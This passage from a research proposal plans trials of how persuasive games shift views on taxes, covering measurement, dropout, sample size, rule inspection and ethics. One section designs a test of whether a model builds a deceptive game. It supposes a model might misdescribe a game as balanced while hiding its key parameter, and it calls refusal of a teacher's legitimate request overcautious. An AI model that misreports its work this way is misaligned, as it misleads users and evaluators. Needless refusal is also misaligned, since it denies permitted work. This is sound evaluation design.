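Jacobs took a similar approach with the cotton-picking game, weakening the main rule instead of removing it because removal might have changed the rest of the experience. Engelbrecht and colleagues removed the argument from their alcohol game's rules, but this also made the game easier, so a difference in players' attitudes could have come from the change in difficulty.

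The closest precedent is *We Don't Play As We Think, But We Think As We Play* (Anderson, Karzmark and Wardrip-Fruin, 2020), which tested a crime game on 110 students. Players manage a city by paying for prevention, such as after-school programmes, or enforcement, such as police raids. Under the "beast" rules, crime comes from individual crooks, whom raids can eliminate for good. Under the "virus" rules, new crime keeps appearing at random, and a raid reduces crime at first but makes the neighbourhood more likely to get worse later. The designers meant the beast rules to favour enforcement and the virus rules to favour prevention.

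The crime game's two sets of rules, beast and virus, had no detectable effect on students' attitudes or on what they thought the game was arguing. Students playing under the virus rules spent nearly twice as much on enforcement as those under the beast rules (13.35 against 7.00), the opposite of what the designers wanted. The best strategy under the virus rules was to balance both approaches to crime carefully, which was harder to discover. This happened even though game scholars had given feedback on the design, so expert review can't replace watching ordinary players.

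Anderson and colleagues conclude that players' beliefs shifted to match their actions, but the students may have played according to views they already held. Students who spent more on enforcement in the crime game supported it more afterwards, with correlations of .49 under the beast rules and .28 under the virus rules. The correlations between spending and students' views before the game were almost as high (.43 and .23).

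The advice to record every action is still sound. When e is 2, revenue falls only if players raise the rate beyond 25%, so someone who never goes above 20% never sees the fall in revenue that makes the argument against high taxes. Researchers could use a log to identify these players.

Researchers should also record who wins. TheScienceBreaker's *It's not just how the game is played* describes an experiment in which people's beliefs about fairness depended mostly on whether they had won, unless the rules were blatantly biased. In the tax game, if the hospital needs revenue of 15, everyone loses when e is 2. Players might then turn against taxes just because they lost. To avoid this, researchers could adjust the hospital's revenue target in each version until about the same share of test players keep it open.

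### What to measure, and when

Participants would rate their support for a tax rise from 0 to 100 before and after playing, as in the main chat trials. They would also estimate how tax revenue would change if the rate rose from 25% to 40%, once for the city in the game and once for their own city. A player who answers "it falls" for the game and "it rises" for their own city has learned the game's rules but doesn't believe they apply at home.

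Beliefs about cause and effect are worth measuring because they are linked to policy views. According to *Shifting attributions for poverty motivates opposition to inequality* (2020), people who attribute poverty to poor people's own characteristics tend to support more restrictive welfare policies. Such beliefs can also help explain why a game backfires. In the small study where SPENT made some students less sympathetic, Roussos and Dovidio traced the change to a stronger belief that people can control whether they are poor.

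Researchers should check whether players noticed an argument. Anderson and colleagues developed a ten-item scale for this, with statements such as "The game was misleading" and "The rules of the game were based on wrong ideas."

To include a real choice, the trial could adapt the petitions and donations that Akbulut and colleagues used. They matched each petition to the participant's final opinion, so signatures measured how committed people were rather than which side they took. In the tax trial, everyone could instead see one petition for the tax rise and one against it, then divide a bonus between the two campaigns. Both signatures and money are worth measuring, because Hernández-Ramos and colleagues found that SPENT players gave slightly more to charity but signed fewer petitions.

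A quiz would test recall of the facts. Researchers would repeat all the measures several weeks or even months later. *Shifting attributions for poverty motivates opposition to inequality* reports that a computer-based poverty simulation still reduced support for inequality 155 days later.

Researchers should measure players' views outside the game. *Eternagram* (2024) describes a text adventure run by ChatGPT that asked players about climate change as they played. Their answers during the game correlated with their answers afterwards, but not with those they had given three weeks earlier. The researchers suspect that the game made later answers more consistent with the ones given during play. Questions asked before the game could also have an effect, so a randomly chosen part of each group could skip them.

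### People who quit and people who would never play

Dropout can make an ineffective game look persuasive. Suppose 400 people are assigned to a game that changes nobody's mind, and their average support for a tax rise is 50 out of 100. Eighty of them, mostly opponents of the tax, quit before the end, and their average is 35. The 320 who finish average 53.75, so support seems to have risen by almost 4 points. To avoid this error, researchers should pay people to answer the final questions even if they quit the game, and compare everyone according to the group they were assigned to.

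Another problem is that many people would never open a political game. De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the enemy*, developed a design that could help. They asked all participants whether they would rather read something from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network, then randomly assigned each person either to read a particular article or to choose one. The Fox and MSNBC articles argued opposite sides of marijuana legalisation, and the Food Network ones were about grocery shopping.

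The political articles had the most effect on people who would have chosen the Food Network. A single article shifted them by up to nearly half the existing gap between the Fox and MSNBC audiences. People who wouldn't choose to play a game might likewise be the easiest to persuade with one, or they might resent having to play it. A trial that recruits only willing players would not measure how these people respond.

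In the tax trial, everyone would say which format they preferred out of the political game, the essay, the chat and the puzzle. Some would then get a format at random, while the rest would choose one. Their choices would show how many people pick the game and whether people choose the format they said they preferred.

### How many participants the trial needs

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 393 people per group, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 1,570. Groups of 393 may be enough to tell whether a game persuades better than an unrelated puzzle. But if the game has an effect of 0.3 and an essay has an effect of 0.2, the difference is only 0.1, so comparing the two takes about 1,570 people per group.

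A "no difference" result is also more informative in a larger trial. With 393 people per group, an estimate of zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.14, so one format could still be noticeably better. With 1,570 per group, the interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.07.

Five groups of 1,570 add up to 7,850 people, fewer than the 10,101 in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues. If only 70% return for the follow-up, researchers would have to start with about 11,200. Adjusting for initial attitudes could reduce these numbers. If attitudes before and after correlate at 0.7, the adjustment removes about half the variance, so roughly 800 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1.

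Testing the rules alone could require fewer players, because the two versions push players in opposite directions. If one version lowers support for the tax rise by 0.15 standard deviations and the other raises it by 0.15, the difference is 0.3, and detecting it takes about 174 players per version.

Studying the people who would choose the game is more expensive. If they make up a tenth of the population, researchers would have to recruit 3,930 people per group to find 393 of them.

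### Inspecting the rules without people

Before anyone plays, an inspector can find out which behaviour a game rewards. *RuleSmith* (2026) offers a method, although its purpose is to make games fair. Two language models play a small strategy game, one as an empire and the other as nomads, and software counts their wins. It then scores the imbalance of the rules:

L = |w_E − 0.5| + |w_N − 0.5| + 0.5 · w_D

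Here w_E and w_N are the shares of games won by the empire and the nomads, and w_D is the share of draws. If the empire wins 60% and the nomads 30%, with 10% drawn, L is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05, or 0.35. The software changes the numbers in the rules and tries again, looking for a lower L.

An inspector of a persuasive game would vary the hidden numbers in the same way, but record which strategy wins instead of aiming for balance. For the tax game, three simple programs can act as mayors, each of whom always sets the same tax rate. Their revenues are:

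| Hidden number e | Mayor who taxes at 20% | Mayor who taxes at 35% | Mayor who taxes at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 17.5 | 27.3 | **34.4** |
| 1 | 16.0 | 22.8 | **25.0** |
| 1.5 | 14.0 | **16.6** | 12.5 |
| 2 | **12.0** | 10.5 | 0 |

The highest tax wins when e is below about 1.18, and the lowest wins when it is above about 1.82. An inspector who finds that the game sets e to 2 therefore knows that it rewards low taxes, and that e would have to fall below about 1.18 for the highest tax to win.

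The next step is to compare e with published evidence. When e is 2, each extra percentage point of tax drives away 2% of the city's original income. Suppose studies of real cities put this figure between 0.3% and 0.9% (an invented range). The highest of the three taxes would win at every value in that range, so the game's lesson would contradict all the evidence. If the studies instead ranged from 0.9% to 2.1%, the lesson would depend on a disputed number, and a fair designer would tell players so. Varying e won't show what the formula leaves out, such as schools that attract families, so the inspector should also compare the game with other models of city finances.

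Games with more choices need more flexible simulated players. *PREFER* (2026) uses AI playtesters with different personas to improve games. A playtester called Thrill Seeker rated a version of the card game Crazy Eights as a poor match for its persona's preferred challenge. The system then added a choice between drawing another card and stopping, with a limit of three draws, and the persona's preference score rose from 2 to 6. An inspector could use personas such as an impatient player or a committed supporter of tax cuts to explore more of a game. But a campaigner could use the same method to make a misleading game more appealing.

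Simulated players that search for the best strategy may also fail to show what people learn from a game. In the crime game, such a player might find the careful balance that works best under the virus rules, while many students relied on raids. Inspectors should therefore test with clumsy players as well as expert ones.

This kind of inspection doesn't work on a world model, because it has no line of code for e. Inspectors could ask for a city where more taxpayers leave, but "more" might not mean the same amount each time, and the new request might also change the streets, the people and how they react. Inspectors could run a scene many times and count how often a police officer threatens the user, but they couldn't change that rate while keeping everything else fixed.

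### Will a model build a deceptive game, and will it disclose its assumptions?

An existing test of persuasive chats provides a template for testing refusals. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, wrote 600 statements in six categories, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. The test instructs a model to argue for a statement to a simulated user who rejects it. A second model judges whether each reply tries to persuade, and a separate tool identifies refusals. The second model's judgements agreed closely with those of human raters.

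Testers could request the same game several times, revealing more about its purpose each time. The first request would be for a city game about taxes. The next would add that e should be set to 2. The last would also say that studies put e near 0.5 and ask the model to hide this so that players vote against a tax rise. If a model refuses only the last request, its refusal depends on the user admitting the deception.

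Testers should include some legitimate requests for false simulations too. A teacher might want a game with a bad assumption for pupils to find, and refusing that request would be overcautious. The grader always has to run the finished game instead of reading the model's reply, because a model could agree to the deceptive request and still set e to 0.5, or describe the game as balanced and set e to 2.

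To test disclosure, testers would have the user leave the choice of numbers to the model. They would then check whether the model tells the user what it assumed, whether players can see those assumptions, and whether the stated values match the code. Counting disclosures could be misleading. If only three of a game's eight hidden numbers can change the winning strategy, a model could disclose six of the eight and still leave out two of the three that matter. Inspecting the game by varying its parameters would show which three those are.

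### Research ethics and debriefing

The human trial would deliberately try to change political opinions, and one version of the game might teach something false, so an independent ethics committee should review the trial first. An internal review board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the studies by Akbulut and colleagues. The researchers thought it would be indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they used small sums of money and invented charities. Participants couldn't leave the browser window to look the charities up.

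Participants should agree to take part knowing that some of the material may be one-sided or inaccurate. Kowal and colleagues cite a persuasion study on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView that raised severe ethical concerns because the researchers did not tell users about it. A warning may make participants more suspicious, but the groups can still be compared fairly if they all get the same one.

Afterwards, researchers have to explain what was false. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. In the tax trial, players could also replay the game with a different value of e and see revenue rise where it had fallen before. Researchers should then ask about taxes again, since some people may keep the false belief. For some topics, researchers should also offer further help. Engelbrecht and colleagues gave players contact details for addiction support groups,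 and about 11% of the players had shown signs of likely alcohol dependence.

Debriefing conflicts with measuring lasting effects. If researchers correct players immediately, they can't measure an uncorrected game's effect weeks later. If they wait, hundreds of people may keep a false belief in the meantime, perhaps through an election. One solution is to give the game's two versions different values of e, both within the range the evidence supports, so that neither teaches a known falsehood. The effect may then be smaller, in which case the trial would need more people. Researchers should also avoid running the trial shortly before a vote, and send the debriefing to participants who drop out.

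### Can simulated people replace participants?

Showing the game to AI models that imitate people would be cheaper and safer, and there is some reason to think this could work. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts.

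But a comparison of formats depends on the size of their effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used an experiment in which people judged the accuracy of political headlines, sometimes with AI feedback. Simulated participants could reproduce the existence and direction of an effect, but not necessarily its size or how much it varied between groups. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) also notes that models can distort effect sizes and have more trouble reproducing interactions, such as a game that persuades supporters but annoys opponents. It cites evidence that extra training can improve predictions for new studies.

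These distortions could reverse the result of the proposed trial. If the true effects are 0.3 for the game and 0.2 for the essay, a simulation that doubles the essay's effect but gets the game's right would wrongly show the essay to be more persuasive. Games may be especially hard to simulate because part of the experience isn't text. A language model can repeat the clicking in My Cotton Picking Life indefinitely, but we can't learn from that how bored a person would get.

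*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers have to validate simulated participants for each use, however capable the model is in general. For games, researchers would have to use simulated players to predict the results of several human trials in advance, then check those predictions before relying on simulations alone.

Simulated people are already useful for finding faults in a study before real people take part. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes having models answer as people from different groups, then reading their reasoning to check whether they all understood a question the same way. In the tax trial, this might show that some participants would take "revenue" to mean the city's income, while others would take it to mean local businesses' income. Researchers could then reword the question.
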